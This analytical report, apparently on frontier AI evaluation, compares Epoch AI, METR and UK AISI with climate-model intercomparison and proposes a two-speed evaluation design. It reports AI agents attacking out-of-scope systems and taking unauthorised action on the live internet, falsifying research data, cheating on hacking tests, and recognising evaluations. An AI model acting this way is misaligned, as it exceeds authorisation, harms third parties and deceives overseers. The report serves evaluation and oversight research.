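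Evaluators can also stop running old tests on frontier models. In the Policy Lab's analysis, eight tests most clearly defined question-answering ability, and the Lab found that evaluators had last run them on models from mid-2024 or earlier. Its estimates of that ability for recent models therefore came from its assumptions. Running a few current models on old tests would be dull work, since they would probably score near the top, but running some mid-range models on both old and new tests would strengthen the link between the two sets.

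### Different harnesses, selected scores

The formula has no term for the harness, so if one model was tested with better tools or more computing time, the index treats any resulting gain in score as capability. Outside sources often test models under different conditions, and Epoch AI complains that they frequently don't report the prompt or temperature. For its own tests, Epoch AI uses consistent settings and repeats most runs, 16 times for GPQA Diamond.

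The effect could be large on an individual test. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores at maximum effort would correspond to about 18 index points, more than the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. ARC-AGI-3 itself was not among the 59 tests in September. Averaging over many tests would reduce the effect, unless the same models benefited from better harnesses on most of them.

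Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across effort settings and hosting companies to measure the upper end of the model's ability. This avoids penalising a model for a badly chosen setting, but it favours models that evaluators have tested more often. If the setting made no real difference and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of six results would on average be almost four points above the model's true score, while a single result would on average equal it.

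Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI says its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this problem because they report results whether good or bad. This is a good answer to selective reporting, but it doesn't help if a developer has trained its model specifically for a test, even when Epoch AI runs that test correctly. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.

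Ho and colleagues looked for such gaming by comparing tests on which major developers had published results with tests on which they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison used 19 tests and a developer can train for a test without publishing a score on it. An average over all models could also hide a single developer that did so.

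Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded the 2025 paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI discloses this in its *Overview* and describes the index as its own independent product. The code is public, so outsiders can check whether a developer's position depends on the choice of tests or assumptions, and the Policy Lab's work shows that it does.

### Capability and behaviour

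The index mostly combines tests of mathematics, programming, science, computer use and games. Its formula assumes that a more capable model will score higher on every test. Safety evaluators also study whether a model deceives its users, cheats on a task or exceeds its instructions. A more capable model could do these things more often or less often, so the assumption need not hold for them. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra might well have had a high index value, but that value would not have shown that the model exceeded what OpenAI had authorised.

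Using the best result makes sense for measuring ability, but many safety questions concern the worst result. An agent that completes a task properly 99 times and deletes a customer's database on the hundredth attempt still has an excellent average score.

Adding rules to a capability test doesn't fully solve this. In the business workflow test that Artificial Analysis added in version 4.3, an agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets zero for the whole task if it violates a guardrail. An agent that completed 70% of the objectives in every task without violating a guardrail would score 70%. So would an agent that completed every objective but violated a guardrail in 30% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of tasks completed in full without a violation. On that measure, the first agent would score 0% and the second 70%.

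A general index can also hide dangerous abilities. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. A model exceptional at hacking but ordinary at everything else would be an example. Epoch AI therefore publishes a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many security tests missing from the general index. A high Cyber ECI shows that a model is good at the hacking tasks evaluators gave it. To find out whether it would also attack systems it was not told to attack, evaluators have to give it the opportunity and watch what it does.

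## UK AI Security Institute testing before and after release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, often tests frontier models before their release, early access that most evaluators lack. It measures what AI models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and studies whether they stay within their instructions. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about one every 24 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released a flagship model every 25 days on average, so AISI could perhaps look at most of them, though not necessarily in depth or before release.

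### When the results appeared

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to selected organisations. AISI had tested the model before its deployment. AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within a week of the announcement; the blogger Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 April.

AISI ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The simulated network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

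OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. AISI published its report on the model 5 to 12 days later, judging by the report's place on AISI's blog between posts dated 28 April and 5 May. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI summarised AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published on the day of release. AISI published its own report later, on 28 September.

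| Model | Announced or released | AISI's results published | Days after announcement or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | by 14 April | 7 or fewer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | no separate announcement | 13 May | 36, from the original announcement |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | between 28 April and 5 May | 5 to 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | summary on 3 September, AISI's report on 28 September | 0 and 25 |

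An evaluation lag starts when evaluators first get the model, so none of these gaps is one. AISI doesn't give that date in its two reports on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI doesn't give it in Astra's system card. The published dates still set limits on two of the lags. AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview after publishing its first report, so the lag for that version was at most 36 days. AISI had Astra before the release, so the lag for its own report on that model was more than 25 days.

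Outsiders who rely on published evidence wait longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compiled the public evidence on the Mythos models' hacking ability, most of it about Mythos Preview. The review appeared about nine weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5 by then.

### What readers could learn on release day

AISI had built a new test for Astra to check whether the model would attack outside software projects that were not part of its task. The test used difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, though nothing in the simulation could reach a real system. Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

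OpenAI published these figures at launch, but its summary didn't give an earlier model's result on the same test. At that point, readers had OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI did not report until 28 September that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than previous OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

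Both comparisons may be right. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own employees' coding tasks, and its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. AISI looked at how the models behave when stuck on a hacking problem, a much rarer situation. But a customer deciding in early September whether to give Astra access to important systems had only OpenAI's more reassuring comparison.

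### Days of access, and kinds of access

Outside evaluators get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days it could run tests at high volume and read the model's reasoning.

In three days of testing, Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times with Astra, which falsified data in 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo found no falsification in another 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour, because the testing period was short and because Astra's reasoning identified the task as a test in 41 to 51% of runs at the two highest effort settings. Solving the second problem would require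 a more convincing task rather than more runs of the same one.

Evaluators also depend on what the developer lets them see. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI lacked full access to GPT-5.5's reasoning, so it left that model out of part of its study of cheating.

### Testing a model that is still changing

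Before release, evaluators usually receive a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in its training. If the developer continues training, the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview under the same name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, an AISI report, says the new version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in April. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) notes that this was only a month after the launch. For about two weeks, AISI's published results had shown Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 level at 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones.

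The rise from three successes to six in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If nine successes fell at random among 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint's ten attempts would include at least six of them about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI would need many more attempts to measure the size of any improvement, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

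Test results from a checkpoint may not hold for the released model. An early checkpoint may be less capable, so a reassuring result can be out of date before launch. The developer may also train away a fault that evaluators found, which makes the published result too harsh. Models can also change after release. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

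Some differences between the tested model and the public one are deliberate. When AISI measures hacking ability, it can have developers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This is the right way to find out what the model can do, but ordinary users can't access the unfiltered version. To judge the safeguards, evaluators have to test again with the filters on. A later change to either the model or the filters can make some of the results obsolete.

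Evaluators could limit the problem by recording which checkpoint they tested and repeating a small part of the tests on the released version. If the scores barely changed, most of the earlier results would probably still hold. This would add days to an evaluation, and the developer would have to tell evaluators when it had stopped changing the model.

### What software can do in a few days

AISI can run many tests at once, and software can score most of them. In its hacking tests, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, so a program can score the test by checking the string. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 attempts. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, dates this evaluation to 25 to 28 July, so it took four days at most.

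AISI has also released optstop, a tool for deciding when to stop repeating a test. It continues testing where the result is still uncertain and stops where more attempts would add little information. If a model passes one task 20 times out of 20 and another 11 times out of 20, another attempt at the second task would be more informative.

Computing still limits what evaluators can learn. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. On its shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, which understates what recent models can do but keeps their scores comparable with those of older models. Without the 2.5 million token limit, the recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

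Individual runs also get longer as models become able to work longer. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra spent 29 hours finding a way to compromise a web browser. Experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. As with a climate simulation, more computers wouldn't shorten such a run.

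### What still takes people

People have to write the test tasks and find out how hard they are. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of these tasks take people eight hours or more, and AISI has few recorded completion times from people for them. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six on every attempt, so AISI was building harder tests.

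Language models can speed up some of this work. In AISI's new test for Astra, other models simulated the internet and the outside projects, so nobody had to build and secure a working copy of each. OpenAI says AISI based the test on recent cases of models attacking real software projects. If the attempt that AISI recorded in late July was one of those cases, AISI designed the test, ran it and reported its findings within about five weeks.

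Building the test environment faster may have made the results slower to interpret. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only because it had recognised the simulation, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do on the actual internet. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model. METR's November update suggests that people also still have to design whole evaluations.

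Reading the results can take even longer. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that its tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. If a test produced 2,000 transcripts of 30 pages each, one person reading a page a minute would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read them all. Ten people, if AISI could spare them, would need two and a half weeks.

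CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reaches the same conclusion from experience. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart at NIST, had tested too many models to read every transcript, so it used language models to search for cheating. AISI has its own tool for this, Inspect Scout, and AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes how the tool can scan thousands of transcripts for faulty test environments, refusals and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Users can check its accuracy against examples that people have labelled, so people still read some transcripts, but far fewer.

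AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows why it can't yet rely on automation alone. Its automatic monitor found that every model in the study tried to cheat on some hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. It couldn't rely on asking the models instead, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes. It says this delays reliable results, but not by how much. METR's one to two weeks per model, which includes reviewing suspicious successes, is probably the best available guide to the delay.

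Reading transcripts can also reveal flaws in a test that the scores alone would not show. In one OpenAI biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. The transcripts showed that some versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI retired the test.

Testing safeguards takes both automated work and expert judgment. OpenAI used about 200,000 processor-hours, or just over eight days on 1,000 processors, for one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards. Four outside companies also tried to get past the safeguards, using both automated methods and human experts. An expert may still have to decide whether an answer would help anyone do harm. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, saw an answer from Astra receive full marks on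 one biosecurity test for the first time, but its experts doubted whether the answer would work well in practice.

People also have to investigate when a test goes wrong. During a four-day test in July, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, in some cases against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of actual harm. On 1 October it described security changes to its testing systems and the work that remained. On 23 October, almost three months after the test, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

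### Should release wait for the results?

Governments or developers could delay a model's release until evaluators have finished, rather than trying to evaluate models faster. CMIP offers no precedent for this, because a centre can use its climate model before submitting any output to CMIP, and a poor result in the REF doesn't stop anyone from using the model afterwards.

OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for internal use of its models. Astra models must go through alignment evaluations that can block their use, and then a period of restricted deployment, before they become widely available inside the company as coding agents. OpenAI's tests also led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In both cases, the company sets the standard and decides whether the model has met it.

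An external rule would relieve some of the time pressure on evaluators. AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave them too little time for the checks needed for reliable results. The rule would also largely solve the checkpoint problem if it required developers to submit a fixed version and start again after any substantial change. And a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them.

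Waiting holds back people who would use the model well. AISI notes that defenders have made significant advances in finding security flaws with recent models, and each week of delay leaves them with weaker tools. Evaluators could also become a bottleneck. If AISI needed four weeks to test each flagship model and could test only one at a time, the four released in September 2026 would have kept it busy until nearly the end of the year.

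Developers may fear that waiting would let competitors overtake them. The top model on Epoch AI's index has typically kept its lead for about seven weeks, so a four-week wait would take up more than half of that time unless rivals had to wait too. The risk of being overtaken by open-weight models is smaller. AISI found that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability.

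A delay also achieves little without a rule about which results would stop a release. OpenAI had AISI's main findings on Astra before the launch and went ahead because it judged that the model was better aligned overall than its predecessor and that the safeguards were sufficient. Another month might have produced the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch, but nobody outside OpenAI could have acted on it. A rule about public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

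Developers can get some of the benefit by releasing a model in stages. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited Astra to businesses. But Plus subscribers started getting Astra about a day after the launch, more than three weeks before AISI published its comparison. A longer first stage for models with dangerous abilities seems easier to justify than a full evaluation before every release, especially since some releases are only smaller versions of a model evaluators already know.

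### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators could also start earlier by working inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. These pledges don't show that any evaluator has started work or could delay a release.

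A team embedded in the company could follow a model through several checkpoints and have its tests working before the final version was ready. It could find out directly what had changed between versions, and might be allowed to read reasoning that the company doesn't share with outsiders. Embedding the team would also remove much of the delay in arranging access. The team would still have to read transcripts and check for cheating, and its members would depend on the company for information while being expected to criticise it.

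Embedded evaluators could also make it harder to compare companies. The 3 out of 10 scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are comparable because AISI ran both models on the same simulated network. If the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own tests, their results might not show which model was more dangerous, even if both teams did excellent work. The teams would need a shared set of tests, and they would have to keep it secret from the companies even though they might have to run it on the companies' computers.

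## Whether rolling intercomparison could keep pace with AI releases

To keep pace with frontier AI releases, evaluators have to publish results while people still need them (timeliness), have enough staff and computing for all the models (capacity), and replace each test before it becomes too easy for the best models (continuity). The simple model below roughly quantifies these conditions. It was developed for this comparison, and nobody has tested it against the records of a real evaluation programme.

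### Timeliness

If a model leads for T weeks and an evaluator publishes a result L weeks after its release, the result covers this share of the lead:

(T − L) / T

The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. If an evaluator first gets a model on release day and produces a result two weeks later, that result is available for the remaining five weeks, or about 71% of the lead. A four-week evaluation would cover about 43% of the lead, and an eight-week evaluation would cover none of it. If the evaluator got access a week before release, a two-week evaluation would cover about 86%.

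Evaluators can easily miss short leads. The six leads that began and ended between August 2025 and April 2026 lasted from 23 to 61 days, for a total of 259 days. Results that arrived two weeks after each release would have covered 68% of that time, and results after four weeks 37%. Results after eight weeks would have covered five days, all during GPT-5's lead.

Publishing in batches delays results even if the tests are instant. If an evaluator publishes once a quarter, results for a model released on a random date appear six and a half weeks later on average. If each leading model holds the lead for seven weeks, 46% would lose it before their results were published. On average, results would be available for only 27% of a model's time in the lead.

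### Capacity

Rolling intercomparison can keep pace only if evaluators have enough time to test each year's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 15 flagships a year. At METR's one to two weeks per model, one team would need 15 to 30 weeks, which fits in a 46-week working year. At four weeks per model, the work would take 60 weeks and require two teams, and at ten weeks per model it would require four.

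Clustered releases can still cause delays. Suppose one team had tested the four flagships of September 2026 in order of release, with access from release day and two weeks for each:

| Model | Released | Testing starts | Result | Days after release | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | 15 September | 14 | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 15 September | 29 September | 26 | 47% |
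| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 29 September | 13 October | 21 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 27 October | 27 | 45% |

With a second team, each of the four results would have taken 14 days. But the two teams would spend only about a third of the year testing flagships, so getting results on time requires spare capacity. Evaluators could use the spare time for longer studies that they can interrupt when a new model appears.

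### Continuity

Before the best models saturate a test, evaluators need to have run a replacement on some of the models already scored on the old one. They can then link the two scales, as Ho and colleagues do for dozens of tests.

Between late January and November 2026, METR had a reliable scale for measuring the strongest models only about a third of the time. If every test suite took ten months to build and stayed useful for three, an evaluator would need to be building about three at once to avoid a gap.

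Linking also has a deadline, because developers withdraw many models after about a year.

### How the four systems compare

| System | Timeliness | Capacity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| REF | Probably met: run times are unpublished, but climate models stay in use for years | Probably met: operators can add workers | Met: it can run revised diagnostics on stored output |
| METR | Partly met: a median of 25 days after release, or 49% of a seven-week lead | Not met: Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no time horizon after more than three months | Met in January 2026, but not from May to November |
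| Epoch AI | Often met: it aims to add many results on release day | Met for the index, largely with other organisations' scores | Met: old and new tests feed one index |
| AISI | Partly met: about 5 to 25 days after release for three models, or 49 to 90% of a seven-week lead | Unclear: more than 30 systems in two years, at varying depth | Partly met: Mythos Preview had mastered its longest short-form hacking tasks while AISI was still building harder ones |

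The REF does well mainly because of conditions that AI evaluators can't reproduce. It works from files that modelling centres have already produced, and a few weeks' delay matters little for a climate model that researchers will use for years.

Of the three AI evaluators, Epoch AI comes closest to keeping pace with releases. When it launched its database of test results, it said it could often add a new model's results on release day, although this was a statement of intent and not a measured lag. Epoch AI uses outside scores for tests that would be too expensive for it to run. Someone still has to pay for those tests, so the index's capacity depends partly on outside evaluators, who may be short of capacity themselves.

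### Models that outlast their lead

The seven-week figure is open to the objection that people keep using a model after a rival overtakes it. A customer who stays with one supplier cares more about when that supplier next improves. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured this for eight developers on 20 tests. Depending on the type of ability, the median developer beat its own best score every 2.5 to 3.3 months. Others rely on a model until its developer withdraws it, often after about a year. The same formula gives very different answers for these periods:

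| What ends the period | Length | Result after 2 weeks | Result after 8 weeks | Result after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model takes the lead | 7 weeks | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| The developer beats its own best score | about 12 weeks | 83% | 33% | 0% |
| The developer withdraws the model | about 52 weeks | 96% | 85% | 50% |

The objection is right for many users, such as a hospital that plans to use one model for a year and can wait eight weeks for a good study. The objection is weaker for safety, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous from its first day, and the formula gives that day the same weight as any other.

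Some research is published after the lifespan of the model it studied has ended. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family named in a study and the study's publication, across 11,628 medical publications. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. For randomised trials, the median was 21 months.

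Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than the time trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other studies. That group included only 22 trials, so the length of trials could still matter.

Academic researchers outside medicine often start with old models too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index, or about eight months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Many of the test dates were estimates, but in the 746 papers that gave a date, the gap was only 3.52 points, or less than three months. Researchers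 could close some of this gap by choosing a newer model at the start, even if they worked no faster.

### What others have proposed

A short search found no published proposal to organise frontier AI evaluation like CMIP, though one may exist. The closest match is a project for AI models that simulate weather and climate. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) adapts the AMIP experiment for models trained on reconstructions of past weather. These models receive the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 2024, and their output follows CMIP formats so that existing evaluation software can read it. Koldunov and Lessig proposed the project in late 2024, and the paper appeared about a year and a half later, in May 2026.

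The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that several of the AIMIP models reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere, but some underestimated the warming trend. The models' results also diverged when researchers raised sea surface temperatures uniformly in the simulations. The review calls success on the historical test "necessary but insufficient". AIMIP shows that the CMIP approach can work for AI models that produce the same physical quantities as climate models. Language models don't produce those quantities.

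Other researchers have proposed ways to keep language model tests up to date, but they disagree about what to do with old scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, adds models continuously and keeps every score unchanged under the version of the test that produced it, so scores are comparable only within a version.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests programming in obscure languages. It promises at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026, and a rerun of every model it has reported. Rerunning gives a cleaner comparison than freezing, but a model that its developer withdraws after a year could take part in only about two updates. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle text that conflicts with what they learned in training, recommends running a fixed set of questions alongside a new set and reporting the two separately,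 because new questions may differ in difficulty as well as date. This is probably the best compromise, since it doesn't depend on withdrawn models and still shows change on identical questions.

Software can also write the replacement questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) uses several AI agents to collect new images, write questions about them and check the answers with other tools. AntiLeakBench, described in the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), generates questions from facts that entered the Wikidata database after a model's training data ended. These methods reduce contamination but may not delay saturation, because questions about new facts can be as easy as questions about old ones.

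In *ArenaBencher*, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) try to make the questions harder as well. Their system works out what ability a question tests, generates alternatives, has a language model check them, and keeps those that expose weaknesses shared by several models. They report that the new questions in mathematics, common sense and safety were harder and separated models better. Questions chosen because today's models fail them could make those models look worse than later ones that are no better overall. None of this produces the long tasks that METR lacked, which also need human completion times.

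*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that METR, Epoch AI and the British and American institutes lack the resources to keep up. It recommends that funders treat continuous evaluation as critical infrastructure and support it steadily instead of through one-off grants. CMIP scientists want similar support for forcings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a developer can change a model or the product around it after an assessment. It describes an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks for such changes through the API and could warn when an assessment has passed its "shelf life".

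Most of this work is plans and first versions. It provides useful parts for a rolling intercomparison, but no evidence that results from one have stayed comparable through several years of frontier releases.

### A design with two speeds

Evaluators could give every release a small automated test and study only selected models in depth. The test might contain a few hundred short tasks in areas such as coding, computer use and following restrictions. A program would score them, and every model would use the same harness. Some tasks would stay the same for years. Evaluators would replace the rest every few months, after running the old and new versions on the same current models.

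When a developer released a model, the evaluators would record its exact version, run the core and publish provisional scores with the settings and number of attempts. If a tool such as stampr-AI detected a later change in the model, they would rerun the core.

Suppose two teams have 92 working weeks a year between them, the core takes three working days per model, and developers release 50 models of all sizes:

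| Work | Calculation | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Core for every release | 50 × 3 days | 30 |
| Studies in depth | 7 × 8 weeks | 56 |
| Spare | 92 − 86 | 6 |

Studying all 50 models for eight weeks each would take 400 team-weeks. The core results could appear within five days, even with a weekend in between, and be available for 90% of a seven-week lead.

Three days per model is optimistic compared with METR's one to two weeks. The core could take three days only if evaluators prepared access in advance and left out tasks that are hard to check for cheating. If it took two weeks per model, the 50 releases alone would need 100 team-weeks, more than the two teams have together.

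Evaluators would study a model more closely if it made a large jump on the core, showed a new dangerous ability or was very widely used. They should also pick one or two models at random, so that developers couldn't predict which models would escape scrutiny and evaluators could find out what the core was missing.

The results of an eight-week study usually arrive after the model has lost its lead, so the study should address a question that will still matter for the next model. AISI's test of what Astra does when it gets stuck on a hacking problem is a good example. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing clinical trials so that the model can be replaced. Evaluators could design their test environments the same way. Once a study had shown which measurements were reliable, they could add the reliable automated ones to the core.

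Epoch AI already works somewhat like this. On 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Epoch AI published a study of that model and five others on tasks from its own work, as listed in its *Our latest work*. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its index. The date suggests that Epoch AI had early access. If so, a closer study need not always come late.

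### What the design takes from CMIP7

The core resembles the DECK, and the in-depth studies resemble CMIP7's community projects, which set their own dates. Running the core automatically on each new release follows the example of the REF. CMIP7 also set a precedent for moving proven measurements into the core when it added three short experiments to the DECK.

Climate modelling centres run the DECK themselves and publish the output, but AI developers who ran the core themselves would see its private questions. Outside evaluators would therefore have to run it, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. Costs cause friction in CMIP too. Dunne and colleagues note that modelling centres carry most of the burden, while credit in the scientific literature goes to those who analyse the output.

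Several parts of the design have no climate counterpart. CMIP doesn't keep its experiments secret, replace them because models have reached the maximum score, or check whether a model has cheated. It also doesn't choose which models deserve closer study, because the CMIP Panel couldn't tell beforehand which would behave differently. AI evaluators can't tell beforehand either, and the core would give them only some of the information they need to choose well.

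### Would quick scores crowd out deeper work?

A score published within days of a release will attract more attention than a report two months later, and funders might decide the score is enough. Quick studies already dominate medicine, where only 2.5% of the publications that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among publications on safety guardrails, the share was 0.7%.

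Automation could free specialists from repeating routine tests for every release and give them time for deeper studies. But managers could just as easily use the time saved to test more models or cut staff. The best way to protect the deeper studies is to reserve staff time for them before the year's releases begin. In the example above, that means reserving 56 of the 92 team-weeks and leaving some minor releases untested if the core takes longer than planned.

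### Would developers train for the core?

Developers would have a strong reason to do well on a test that every model takes. Keeping some questions private helps, but not always. Dave and colleagues simulated six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 tests over 40 simulated months. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions rewarded. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and many of its settings are their own assumptions. Even so, a private test has to measure something users need.

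Evaluators could use the permanent questions only to link versions of the core, and compare models on the private ones. *EsoLang-Bench* also withholds results on individual private problems, so that developers can't train for the ones their models failed. A model that did much better on the permanent questions than on private ones of similar difficulty may have been trained on the permanent ones.

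Evaluators who test a model through its developer's API send the questions to the developer's computers, so the questions can't be kept completely private. The evaluators would need the developer to agree not to keep the questions or train on them, and should still replace them regularly. Developers could still train for the general type of task in the core, which does little harm if it also makes the model better at similar work for users. The in-depth studies are the best chance of finding out whether such training has improved only the score.

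### What if developers refuse access?

For a publicly released model, the core needs only the access that any customer can buy. A developer could still refuse early access or hide the model's reasoning, which would delay some results and make others harder to interpret. But developers may also have reasons to cooperate, since *M-GATE* offers to test unreleased models with them, and they could then launch with an independent score.

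Evaluators could list a model as untested and state whether the developer had refused, which would put some pressure on companies that want business customers. Governments can apply more pressure. Dave and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. A shared core could become one of those protocols, although requiring developers to evaluate their models does not require them to let outsiders do it.

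None of this would give independent evaluators access to models that developers release only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Developers often restrict a model because of its dangerous abilities, so the core could miss some of the models that most need testing. To test those, evaluators would need to negotiate early access, as AISI has, or have a law that requires developers to provide it.
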